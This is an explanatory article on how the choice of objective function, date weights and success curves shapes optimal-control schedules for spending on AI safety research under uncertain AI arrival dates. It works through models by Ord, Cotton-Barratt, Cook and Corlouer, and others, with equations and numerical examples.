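# Choosing the objective function in dynamic models of safety research timing

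## The scheduling problem and the parts of its objective

Dynamic models of safety research timing are mathematical models of how quickly to use a limited supply of money or labour to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe before transformative AI arrives, when nobody knows the arrival date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord is a philosopher who works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

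A planner who believes a forecast like that has no fixed deadline to work back from. In these models, the planner may be a foundation, a laboratory or a whole community of donors treated as one person. Research paid for now will exist if AI comes early. Investing the money first pays for more research in total, but that research may come too late. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to save: if AI arrives safely, any money left can still be spent on good things.

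The objective function defines what makes one schedule better than another, as a single quantity that the model maximizes or minimizes. It could be the probability that the transition to transformative AI goes safely, the expected value of what follows, or human welfare weighted by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. The choice can greatly change which schedule is best. An early draft of the Forum essay minimized the probability of extinction, and under some conditions its best schedule spent the entire budget at a certain point. The later version counts the money left over after a safe arrival, and its best schedule spends a much smaller share of the budget each decade. In both versions, the best schedule spends faster when timelines are shorter.

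### Reasons to work early or late

The problem was discussed informally before it was modeled mathematically. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good and found reasons to work earlier and reasons to work later.

The reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. If she had worked later, she would have known better what to work on. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

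However, Ord gave four reasons to start early. Course setting, which means finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, is more valuable the sooner it happens. So is self-improvement, such as training, because people then have longer to use the skills. Growth can be even more valuable, since an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. The last reason is serial depth. Some research has to be done in stages, each building on the one before, so extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this reason because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

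Experts surveyed at the time expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. With 25 to 35 years left, Ord recommended focusing the next decade more on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the direct research until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was credible or give the field some academic standing. His recommendation depends heavily on the long timeline. By 2026 Ord put about a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI within five years, which lowers the expected value of a project by roughly a fifth if it needs five years to produce results. He still guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

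Ord's 2014 essay has no objective function. He describes work as "worth more" at one time than at another without specifying units. This is enough to sort kinds of work into early and late, but not to determine whether a safe arrival in 2060 counts for as much as one in 2030, or how much money to reserve for other causes. Ord ended by suggesting that quantitative models might help.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, valued a little extra work on a problem at the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. This product is a marginal chance of averting existential catastrophe. He chose this unit partly for convenience, because he had no good way to trade risk reduction against more ordinary goods. He therefore compared only different kinds of risk reduction, whose benefits share a unit. He also gave two reasons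 for early work that were not on Ord's list: some other disaster may strike before later work pays off, and only people alive today can do anything about the scenarios in which AI comes soon.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats scheduling as a control problem in which the unknown is a funder's entire path of spending (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for the arriving technology). Newer models schedule computing power instead of donors' money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a regulator minimizes the risk of catastrophe summed over the development period. Gan caps the services that customers lose during that period instead of including them in the objective. This avoids having to say how many lost services a point of risk is worth, although somebody still has to choose the cap.

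Ord's trade-off also appears in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where knowledge gained early protects more of the development path but has more time to become outdated before the later models appear. In the paper's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. A twelve-month pause for safety research at the first milestone cuts it to 15 percent, and no later start lowers it further. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have become outdated. The 75 percent is an assumption, so the ranking of start dates is more informative than the risk levels.

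### The moving parts

The *control*, written $x(t)$, is the thing the planner chooses: spending on safety per year at date $t$. A schedule is the whole function, from today onwards. Money not yet spent is $M(t)$. It earns interest at rate $r$ and shrinks with spending:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM(t) - x(t).$$

Labour fits this less neatly, because a researcher's time cannot be saved for later. In the comments under the Forum essay, its author suggests treating recruitment and training as the investment, since labour spent on capacity now yields more labour later. The author concedes that even this is awkward, because a person who does research this year can also do research next year, while a dollar can be spent only once.

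Spending builds the *safety stock* $S(t)$, the accumulated safety research and influence available at date $t$. A simple rule, which Cook and Corlouer use in a stripped-down version of their model, is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = x(t)^{\eta}, \qquad 0<\eta<1.$$

The exponent $\eta$ makes returns diminish within each year. With $\eta = 0.5$, spending 1 unit a year for four years adds 4 to the stock, while spending all 4 units in one year adds only 2. Bunching the spending therefore adds less to the stock, whatever the objective. In some models the stock also decays, which captures part of what Ord meant by nearsightedness.

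The *arrival distribution* $p(t)$ is the probability density for transformative AI arriving at date $t$, so the area under the curve between two dates is the chance of arrival between them. $P(t)$ is the chance that AI has arrived by $t$. The *hazard rate*, $p(t)/(1-P(t))$, is the chance per unit of time that AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. It is easy to confuse with $p(t)$. If the chance of arrival is 5 percent in every year that begins without transformative AI, then the second year's chance as seen from today is only 4.75 percent, because there is a 5 percent chance that AI will have arrived in the first year.

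The planner takes $p(t)$ as given, so safety spending affects how well AI's arrival goes but not when it happens. *Continuous control with stochastic stopping time*, a RAND Corporation study, uses the same set-up for general control problems in which only the stopping time is random and its distribution is known. Cook and Corlouer list taking $p(t)$ as given among their limitations, since successful policy work might delay AI. *An Optimal Control Problem With a Random Stopping Time* provides the mathematics for relaxing this assumption, covering processes whose chance of stopping depends on the state of the system and the planner's choices.

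The *success function* $Q(S)$ turns the stock at arrival into a probability that the transition goes safely. Its shape matters a good deal. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve, the logistic

$$Q(S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}},$$

where $S_0$ is the stock that gives even odds and $l$ sets the steepness. With $S_0 = 50$ and $l = 0.1$ (made-up values), going from 10 units to 20 raises the chance of success by about 3 percentage points, going from 45 to 55 raises it by about 24, and going from 80 to 90 is back to 3. A planner far down the left tail gets little from a little research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes a curve with diminishing returns from the start, so the earliest research always helps most. Nobody has data that would settle which is closer to the truth.

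### The general objective

Two things remain. The *terminal payoff* is the value the model assigns at the moment AI arrives: $V_{\text{success}}$ if the transition goes safely and $V_{\text{failure}}$ if it does not. (Two outcomes are a simplification, and Cook and Corlouer point out that near misses may lie in between.) The *date weight* $w(t)$ is how much the objective counts a success at date $t$ relative to a success today. Then

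$$J=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,w(t)\,\Big[Q(S(t))\,V_{\text{success}}+\big(1-Q(S(t))\big)\,V_{\text{failure}}\Big]\,dt.$$

The term in square brackets is the expected payoff if AI arrives at $t$, given the research in place by then. The integral averages this payoff over all possible arrival dates.

Suppose AI comes in 5, 15 or 30 years, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a schedule makes the chance of success 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 at those dates. If every date counts equally, and success scores 1 and failure 0, then $J = 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.52$, the overall probability of a safe transition. If success instead scores 100 and failure −20, $J$ is 42.4. A rival schedule with more early work, giving 0.4, 0.5 and 0.65, gets 0.525 on the first scoring and 43 on the second, so it ranks higher on both.

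That is no accident of the numbers. Rearranging the formula gives

$$J=\text{constant}+\int_0^\infty p(t)\,w(t)\,\big(V_{\text{success}}-V_{\text{failure}}\big)\,Q(S(t))\,dt,$$

and the constant does not depend on the schedule. Only the gap between success and failure matters, and if the gap is the same at every date, even its size drops out. Calling the future a trillion times more valuable changes nothing about when to do the research, so long as safety is the only thing the money can buy. A gap that varies with the date does matter, and it works exactly as a date weight would. Halving what is at stake in 2060 and halving the weight on 2060 lead to the same schedule.

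Some objectives also include a *running payoff* $u(t)$, value that accrues during the years before AI arrives, such as consumption or years of life. It adds a second term:

$$\int_0^\infty \big(1-P(t)\big)\,w(t)\,u(t)\,dt.$$

The payoff at $t$ is multiplied by $1-P(t)$ because it accrues only if AI has not yet arrived. Andrews and Vladimirsky (2013), in *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes*, derive the same split for a process that may end after any step. They add up the total cost for each possible end date, then swap the order of the sums. This multiplies each running cost by the chance that the process is still going, and each terminal cost by the chance that it ends just then. If the process has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, the tenth year's running payoff gets a weight of $0.95^9$, or about 0.63. A terminal payoff at the end of that year gets a weight of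 $0.05 \times 0.95^9$, or about 0.03.

A running payoff affects the schedule only if spending on safety changes that payoff. Consumption can affect the schedule because people give some of it up to pay for research. If people would enjoy the same years of life before AI arrives whatever the planner does, those years are another constant and don't affect the schedule.

The objectives in the literature, and the two adjustments that modellers often make to them, change different parts of the formula:

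| Choice | Terminal payoff | Date weight | Running payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a safe transition | 1 for success, 0 for failure | 1 at every date | None |
| Expected value after arrival | Value of the future, which may depend on the date or on money left over | Usually 1 | None |
| Welfare weighted by survival | Welfare of the people alive at arrival | Chance of still being alive at $t$ | Welfare before arrival |
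| Adding pure time preference at yearly rate $\rho$ | Unchanged | Multiplied by $e^{-\rho t}$ | Unchanged, but the new weight applies |
| Adding other catastrophes | Unchanged | Multiplied by the chance that none has struck by $t$ | Unchanged, but the new weight applies |

### Optimal control and shadow values

Choosing a schedule means choosing a level of spending for every date at once, because a dollar spent this year, and the interest it would have earned, can't be spent next year. Optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with such problems, looks for the schedule that maximizes an objective, given the rules by which the stocks change. Its central result is the maximum principle, which the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students developed in 1956. The principle reduces the problem of choosing a whole schedule to a smaller problem at each date, provided the planner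 knows what the stocks are worth at that date. More complicated models require a computer search, and Cook and Corlouer warn that their search does not always find the best schedule.

The *shadow value* (or costate) of a stock at a given date is how much the objective rises if one more unit of the stock is available then. Money and the safety stock each have a shadow value. At each date the planner should spend up to the point where the research bought by the last dollar, valued at the shadow value of safety, is worth as much as the dollar would be if kept. Research finished at date $t$ helps only if AI arrives after $t$. So if research never becomes obsolete, its shadow value at $t$ is a sum over all later arrival dates. Each date contributes the product of its probability, its date weight, the gap in value between success and failure, and the amount by which one more unit of research would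 raise the chance of success.

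## How weighting arrival dates shifts effort earlier or later

The probability of an arrival date and the weight on that date enter the shadow value of research only as a product. A planner who gives late successes less weight therefore chooses the same schedule as one who weights all successes equally but thinks late arrival less likely. The weight may decline over time because of pure time preference or because another catastrophe could strike first, but the effect on the schedule is the same.

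### Two possible arrival dates

Suppose AI arrives in year 5 with probability 0.3, or in year 20 with probability 0.7. The planner has one unit of money, spends a share $e$ of it on research in time for the early date, and invests the rest. If AI has not arrived by year 5, the invested money doubles over the next 15 years (about 4.7 percent a year), and the planner spends it all on research in time for the late date. Each unit of money buys one unit of research, and research never goes out of date. The stock of safety research is then $e$ at the early date and $e + 2(1-e) = 2-e$ at the late one.

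The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the research stock, $S$. Cotton-Barratt argued for this relationship in cases where nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years to solve, and the solution is equally likely to come during each doubling in that range. Each doubling of effort then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so an extra unit of work raises that chance in proportion to $1/S$.

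Let $\omega$ be the weight on a late success divided by the weight on an early one. The early scenario's share of the total weighted probability is

$$\theta=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\,\omega}.$$

If saved money grows by a factor $g$, the best $e$ maximizes

$$\theta \ln e+(1-\theta)\ln\big(g-(g-1)e\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\theta}{e}=\frac{(1-\theta)(g-1)}{g-(g-1)e}.$$

The left side is the gain in the early scenario from spending slightly more early. The right side is the loss in the late scenario. It contains $g-1$ and not $g$ because research bought early still exists in year 20, so the planner loses only the growth on the money. Solving for $e$ gives

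$$e=\frac{\theta g}{g-1},$$

or $e=1$ if the formula exceeds 1. If early research were useless in year 20, the planner would simply split the budget in the proportions $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. The factor $g/(g-1)$ raises the early share because early research helps at both dates. With $g=2$, it doubles it.

| Late weight ÷ early weight | Yearly change in weight over 15 years | $\theta$ | Best early share |
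|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2.7% | 0.22 | 44% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.74 | −2% | 0.37 | 73% |
| 0.47 | −5% | 0.48 | 95% |

Below a ratio of about 0.43, the planner spends everything early.

The ratio of 0.74 is a 2 percent yearly decline compounded over the 15 years between the dates, $\exp(-0.02\times 15)$. Cook and Corlouer's best guess for the yearly decline is 2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 5 percent. In the two-date example, that interval gives early shares from 63 to 95 percent.

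A yearly decline in weight matters less when the plausible dates are close together. If the dates were 5 years apart, a 2 percent decline would give a ratio of 0.905 and an early share of 64 percent, assuming money still doubled between them. At the original rate of return, money would grow by only 26 percent, and the planner would spend everything early with or without the decline. The same rate matters much more over long spans. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a success in 2100 counts for only 21 percent as much as one in 2022.

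The weight can also rise with the date. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how good the future would be if humanity avoids a takeover by AI. Its two estimators judged that future 1.29 and 1.54 times as valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. Used as weight ratios in the example, these numbers give early shares of 50 and 44 percent. However, they thought authoritarian states would have more influence by 2045. Comparing 2045 with 2027 gives ratios of about 0.67 and 0.98, and early shares of 78 and 61 percent. So the direction of the shift depends on which later date the planner compares with 2027. The estimators say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

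Using a weight that shifts spending too early does little harm, because early research keeps its value in year 20 and money spent too soon is only partly wasted. Suppose every date counts equally, so the best early share is 60 percent. A planner who spends 73 percent early does as badly as one who loses 1 percent of the budget and schedules the rest perfectly. Spending 95 percent early is equivalent to losing 6 percent.

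Date weights can also have a small effect compared with disagreements about the facts. Cotton-Barratt compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, counting success equally at both. He multiplied three ratios: how likely the early problem is compared with the late one, how relevant today's work is to each, and how many more resources the late problem will eventually attract. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes the early work about 3.3 times as valuable. Counting a late success as 0.74 of an early one would raise this to about 4.5. But estimates of the first ratio alone varied tenfold, from 0.17 to 1.7.

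A date weight is more likely to change whether early or late work is better when the other considerations nearly balance. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work done now attracts more work later, and the early work is 0.66 times as valuable as the late work. Weighting late arrival less than 0.66 times as heavily as early arrival would make the early work more valuable.

### Success functions of other shapes

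The logarithm determines the size of these shifts, but not their direction. Let $Q$ be any continuous, strictly increasing success function. The chance of success is $A(e)=Q(e)$ at the early date and $B(e)=Q(g-(g-1)e)$ at the late one. As long as saved money grows, $A$ rises with $e$ and $B$ falls.

Now raise the late weight from $\omega$ to $\omega'$. Let $e_1$ be a best early share before the change and $e_2$ a best share after it. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

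$$0.3A(e_1)+0.7\omega B(e_1)\ \ge\ 0.3A(e_2)+0.7\omega B(e_2),$$

$$0.3A(e_2)+0.7\omega' B(e_2)\ \ge\ 0.3A(e_1)+0.7\omega' B(e_1).$$

Adding the two lines cancels every $A$ and leaves

$$(\omega'-\omega)\big(B(e_2)-B(e_1)\big)\ge 0.$$

So $B(e_2)$ is at least as large as $B(e_1)$. Since $B$ falls as $e$ rises, $e_2$ cannot be larger than $e_1$, which means that raising the weight on late success never raises the best early share.

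Economists call such results monotone comparative statics. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare criticise the usual textbook explanation, which balances marginal benefit against marginal cost, because it suggests that the result needs diminishing returns. The result requires neither diminishing returns nor smooth functions. If $Q$ has flat stretches, several early shares may tie for best, so the comparison has to be between sets of best shares. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lecture 5* defines a suitable ordering. For any best share from before the late weight rose and any from after, the larger of the two must be among the best before the rise, and the smaller among the best after it.

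With many arrival dates, the argument proves only that the chance of success shifts on balance towards the dates that gained weight. The chance need not rise at every one of those dates.

"Never raises" also allows for no change at all, and an S-shaped success function can produce exactly that. Take the logistic curve with even odds at a stock of 1, the amount of research the planner gets by spending everything early. The curve is symmetric around that point, so $Q(2-e)=1-Q(e)$, and the objective becomes

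$$0.3\,Q(e)+0.7\,\omega\,\big(1-Q(e)\big)=0.7\,\omega+(0.3-0.7\,\omega)\,Q(e).$$

The planner should spend nothing early if $\omega$ is above 0.43, where the bracket multiplying $Q(e)$ is negative, and everything early if $\omega$ is below 0.43, where the bracket is positive. The early share is therefore zero at ratios of 1, 0.74 and 0.47. Increasing the yearly decline from 5 to 6 percent is then enough to lower the ratio from 0.47 to 0.41, which raises the early share from zero to 100 percent.

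With a steepness of 4, saving everything gives a 2 percent chance of success at the early date and 98 percent at the late one, while spending everything early gives 50 percent at both. Because the curve's midpoint equals the whole early budget, each percentage point of success gained at the early date lowers success at the late date by exactly one point. The planner therefore optimizes for whichever date has more weighted probability. If the midpoint were lower, the best share to spend early would change gradually instead of jumping.

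Cook and Corlouer also use an S-shaped curve, and in their examples, raising the discount rate from 0.5 to 2 to 5 percent increases present spending. When the planner expects AI by about 2030, saving for a late arrival is only occasionally the best plan. It is best in one case where the chance of success if AI came immediately is 0.1 percent and the discount rate is 0.5 percent. A planner with ten times the baseline wealth does best by heading straight for the steep part of the curve, while one with a tenth of the baseline does best by saving to reach it later.

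### Spending year by year

With a continuous range of arrival dates, the planner chooses a rate of spending $x(t)$. Suppose money earns interest at rate $r$, research accumulates as $dS/dt=x^{\eta}$ and nothing depreciates. Two shadow values determine the schedule. A dollar available at date $t$ could have grown from an earlier one, so the shadow value of money falls at rate $r$. The shadow value of research, with the gap between success and failure set to 1, is

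$$\lambda(t)=\int_t^\infty p(s)\,w(s)\,Q'(S(s))\,ds.$$

$Q'$ is how much one more unit of research raises the chance of success. As arrival dates pass, $\lambda$ falls by $p\,w\,Q'$ per year.

The last dollar spent at each date buys $\eta x^{\eta-1}$ units of research, so on the best schedule $\lambda\,\eta\,x^{\eta-1}$ equals the shadow value of money. Both sides must then change at the same percentage rate:

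$$-\frac{p\,w\,Q'}{\lambda}-(1-\eta)\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt}=-r.$$

Rearranging gives the spending rule:

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left[\,r-\frac{p(t)\,w(t)\,Q'(S(t))}{\int_t^\infty p(s)\,w(s)\,Q'(S(s))\,ds}\right].$$

The interest rate $r$ is the reward for waiting. The fraction is the share of research's remaining value lost per year of waiting, because AI may arrive before the research is ready. Spending rises while $r$ exceeds the fraction and falls once the fraction is larger. The factor $1/(1-\eta)$ measures how strongly spending responds. When returns diminish quickly within each year, $\eta$ is small and the planner keeps spending fairly even.

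For a small funder who barely moves the overall stock, $Q'$ is roughly constant. The fraction is then the hazard rate of AI's arrival if all dates count equally, and $h+\rho$ if the weight declines at a yearly rate $\rho$ and the hazard rate is a constant $h$. With interest at 5 percent, a hazard rate of 5 percent and $\eta=0.5$, equal weights make spending flat, at 5 percent of the initial fund a year. If the weight declines by 2 percent a year, spending starts at 9 percent of the fund and falls by 4 percent a year, whereas if the weight rises by 2 percent a year, spending starts at 1 percent and grows by 4 percent a year. Cook and Corlouer's guess for research is $\eta=0.3$, which dampens the response, so the 2 percent decline gives a starting rate of about 8 percent.

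If a forecast gives little chance of arrival in the next few years, spending starts low and rises. Cook and Corlouer found this in an alternative model, where the planner builds up capacity and then uses it for direct work that soon goes out of date. Use of capacity peaked after the most likely arrival date, because capacity was still growing faster than the weighted probability was falling. They warn that their fitted forecasts put very little probability on the next few years, and that a higher probability would raise initial spending.

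Research depreciates. Cook and Corlouer guessed a rate of about 3 percent a year, and thought that between 1 and 30 percent of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AI arrived in 2050. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* weighs this loss against the longer protection that early research gives. For the small funder facing constant rates, the two effects cancel because depreciation adds the same amount to the reward for waiting and to the fraction, so spending grows or falls at the same rate as it would without depreciation. If arrival is most likely around a date far in the future, depreciation favours waiting, since research done now will have decayed by then.

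A similar fraction appears in Gan, where the shadow value of safety knowledge equals the catastrophe hazard still ahead. This value falls each month by that month's share of the remaining hazard, which pushes safety work earlier. Discounting pushes it later, because Gan discounts the services that customers give up but not the catastrophes, so giving up later services lowers the objective by less. At 3 percent a year, this effect is small. While neither use of compute hits a limit, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute still falls by at least 10 percent a month. The effect of a discount rate therefore depends on which part of the objective it applies to.

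A best schedule must satisfy the spending rule while spending is positive. With an S-shaped $Q$, a poor schedule can satisfy it too, so the planner still has to compare candidate schedules.

### When the size of the future matters

When money can buy only safety, multiplying the payoff gap between success and failure by the same number at every date doesn't change the best schedule. The number cancels from the fraction in the spending rule and from $\theta$ in the two-date example. Adding a constant to the payoff doesn't change the best schedule either.

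Cook and Corlouer separate the chance that research matters from optimism and pessimism that no spending can affect. Suppose that, whatever anyone does, there is a 20 percent chance that AI will go well and a 30 percent chance that it will go badly, which leaves a 50 percent chance that research matters. The overall chance of success at a given date is $0.2+0.5\,Q(S)$, and the best schedule is the one that maximizes $Q$ alone. Pessimism of this kind, however strong, therefore gives a planner no reason to spend earlier or later.

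This works for multiplying by a constant or adding one, but not for every rescaling. For example, replacing the success probability at each date with its square root would give relatively more weight to dates with poor odds and could change the schedule. Applying any increasing function to the final total leaves the ranking of schedules unchanged, which is why Gan can minimize cumulative hazard and get the same answer as minimizing the probability of catastrophe.

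The size of the future does affect total safety spending once safety competes with other goods. In the two-date example with equal weights, suppose the planner can also buy other goods worth 1 per unit of money. Let $V$ be the value of a successful transition, and suppose each 1 percent increase in research adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. Spending a total of $z$ on safety then gives the planner $0.1V\ln z-z$, plus a constant, which is largest at $z=0.1V$. If $V$ is 5, half the budget goes to safety. If $V$ is 10, all of it does, so raising $V$ further has no effect. At every value of $V$, 60 percent of safety spending goes to the early period.

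That separation between how much to spend and when to spend it depends on the logarithm. With an S-shaped success function, a larger safety budget may bring the steep part of the curve within reach by the early date, and a larger $V$ then also changes the timing. The timing can also change if money left over after a safe arrival has value, because saving is then useful even when AI comes early.

Some work makes the future better instead of making a safe transition more likely, so the payoff itself depends on effort. Forethought multiplies the improvement by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, since the improvement is worth nothing if AI takes over. It thinks that chance is higher when AI arrives later, and tentatively advises people doing this work to focus on arrival around 2045. For work that reduces takeover risk, the date weight is instead the value of the future after a safe arrival,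 which both estimators put highest in 2035. Two people with the same forecast and values may therefore need different date weights if they do different kinds of work.

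## Maximizing the probability that the transition goes safely

The simplest objective in these models scores a safe transition 1 and everything else 0. If every arrival date also counts equally, the general formula shrinks to

$$J=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(S(t))\,dt,$$

the overall probability that the transition goes safely. A planner who maximizes it ignores how good the future is after a safe arrival, whether success comes in 2030 or 2060, and what else the money could have bought.

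### Why ignore everything else

The usual defence of this objective starts from the size of the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that for every second humanity delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies, it loses the chance to create more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should minimize existential risk, even if that delays settlement, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1 percent of that time.

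The same arithmetic shows how much weight to give a success at each date. A success that comes 30 years later loses 30 years out of a billion, which lowers its weight by three millionths of one percent. Weighting all dates equally is therefore a very good approximation if one accepts the premises, chiefly that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs and that the values of separate lives add up.

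Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned this into a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Survival alone is not enough, because he also counted permanent stagnation and irreparably flawed futures as existential catastrophes. He supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it. That makes about $10^{16}$ lives, so cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral goals.

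Maxipok covers every kind of existential catastrophe, but the scheduling models cover only work on AI. Other catastrophes affect these models only through the date weight.

### Preparing for early or late arrival

Cotton-Barratt applies this objective to one extra unit of work in two models. In the first, which multiplies the ratios of probability, relevance and total work, preparing for AI by 2035 is 3.3 times as valuable as preparing for AI in the following 50 years. This assumes that extra work doesn't change how much work other people do.

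The second model goes to the other extreme. Work attracts more work, so the total on each problem grows exponentially. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 years of labour on a problem and a donor pays for 10 more. The total will then be 1 percent higher than it would have been at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, 1 percent more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total has reached 5,000 years or 50,000, so the deadline no longer matters. What matters is how far the donation raises the total in percentage terms, which depends on the work already done, $H$. With $p$ for the probability of each scenario and $v$ for the value of extra work on it, the ratio is

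$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}}=\frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}}\times\frac{H_{\text{later}}}{H_{\text{soon}}}=0.22\times3=0.66.$$

If only growth effects count, work for late arrival is about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more work, and suggested more tentatively that the field should pay more attention to early arrival.

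Only eight researchers estimated the ratio of probabilities, and each of the other inputs had only five estimates. Estimates of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and estimates of relevance from 0.5 to 3. Multiplying all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. These are extremes, but Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. He also warned that the answer could change substantially if returns are not logarithmic.

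The ratio of probabilities is probably the most out-of-date estimate. A smooth curve through Ord's 2026 forecast gives a probability of about 40 percent for arrival by 2035 and slightly more for the following 50 years, so the ratio is about 0.9. In the growth model, if the estimate of 3 for past work still holds, any ratio above a third favours early arrival, and a ratio of 0.9 makes early work 2.7 times as valuable. Forethought also thinks that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work doing best at the shorter end of that range.

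### From money to a probability of success

Where Cotton-Barratt valued one extra unit, Cook and Corlouer looked for the whole schedule. They treat all the money that donors have set aside for AI risk as a single fund and divide its spending between research, $x_R$, and influence, $x_I$. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence is control over how others develop AI, whether through personal connections or through laws. The fund grows at a rate $r(t)$:

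$$\frac{dM}{dt}=r(t)\,M-x_R-x_I.$$

The stocks of research $R$ and influence $I$ follow similar equations:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=x_R^{\eta_R}R^{\alpha_R}-\delta_R R,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=x_I^{\eta_I}I^{\alpha_I}\,c(t)-\delta_I I.$$

The exponent $\eta$ works as before, and $\delta$ is the yearly depreciation. A positive $\alpha$ means that having more of a stock makes it cheaper to add to. The factor $c(t)$ is how much influence a given amount of spending buys as more people compete for it. Cook supplied the best guesses, after thinking about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more":

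| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the stock from doubling a year's spending | 1.23 times ($\eta=0.3$) | 1.15 times ($\eta=0.2$) |
| Effect of the existing stock, $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Yearly depreciation, $\delta$ | 3% | 25% |
| Competition, $c(t)$ | None | 1 in 2015, 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 |

These numbers make it hard to decide when to buy influence. Half of the influence the fund buys today will be gone in 2.8 years, which is a reason to wait, but waiting also means paying more, since influence eventually costs 30 times as much as it did in 2022.

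The two stocks combine into what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness, which plays the part of the safety stock:

$$S=\big(\gamma R^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)I^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the relative importance of research, and $\rho$ is how easily one stock can replace the other. At $\rho=1$, they are perfect substitutes. Cook guesses that $\rho$ is 0.3, so neglecting either stock leaves a planner much less prepared. If the two are equally important, a planner with 100 units of research and no influence is only as well prepared as one with 10 units of each.

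Preparedness determines the chance of success through the logistic curve introduced earlier. Cook and Corlouer define an easy, a medium and a hard version of the problem by the chance of success if AI arrived immediately (25, 10 or 4 percent) and the steepness $l$ (0.20, 0.10 or 0.05). Reaching even odds takes 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one.

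The objective is then

$$U=\int_0^\infty Q(S(t))\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

The date weight $e^{-dt}$, with $d$ at 2 percent a year, mostly represents the risk of other catastrophes, although a commenter on Cook and Corlouer's essay thought 2 percent was far too high for that. This use fits Bostrom's rule because it does not treat a success as less valuable for coming late.

To find the best schedule, Cook and Corlouer use the Hamiltonian, which adds the objective's current gain to the value of the changes in the three stocks:

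$$\mathcal{H}=Q\,p\,e^{-dt}+v_M\frac{dM}{dt}+v_R\frac{dR}{dt}+v_I\frac{dI}{dt}.$$

Each $v$ is a shadow value. Setting the derivatives with respect to $x_R$ and $x_I$ to zero gives

$$v_R\,\eta_R\,x_R^{\eta_R-1}R^{\alpha_R}=v_M=v_I\,\eta_I\,x_I^{\eta_I-1}I^{\alpha_I}c(t),$$

so the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved are all worth the same. Each shadow value changes over time at minus the derivative of $\mathcal{H}$ with respect to its stock. For research, with $\alpha_R=0$, that is

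$$\frac{dv_R}{dt}=-p\,e^{-dt}\,Q'(S)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial R}+\delta_R v_R.$$

The first term is the same loss as in the simpler model. The second arises because research done earlier has had more time to depreciate, so a unit still usable at a later date is worth more. At the end of the planning period, the fund must be empty and additional research or influence must be worth nothing. A computer then searches for a schedule that meets all these conditions.

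### How fast to spend

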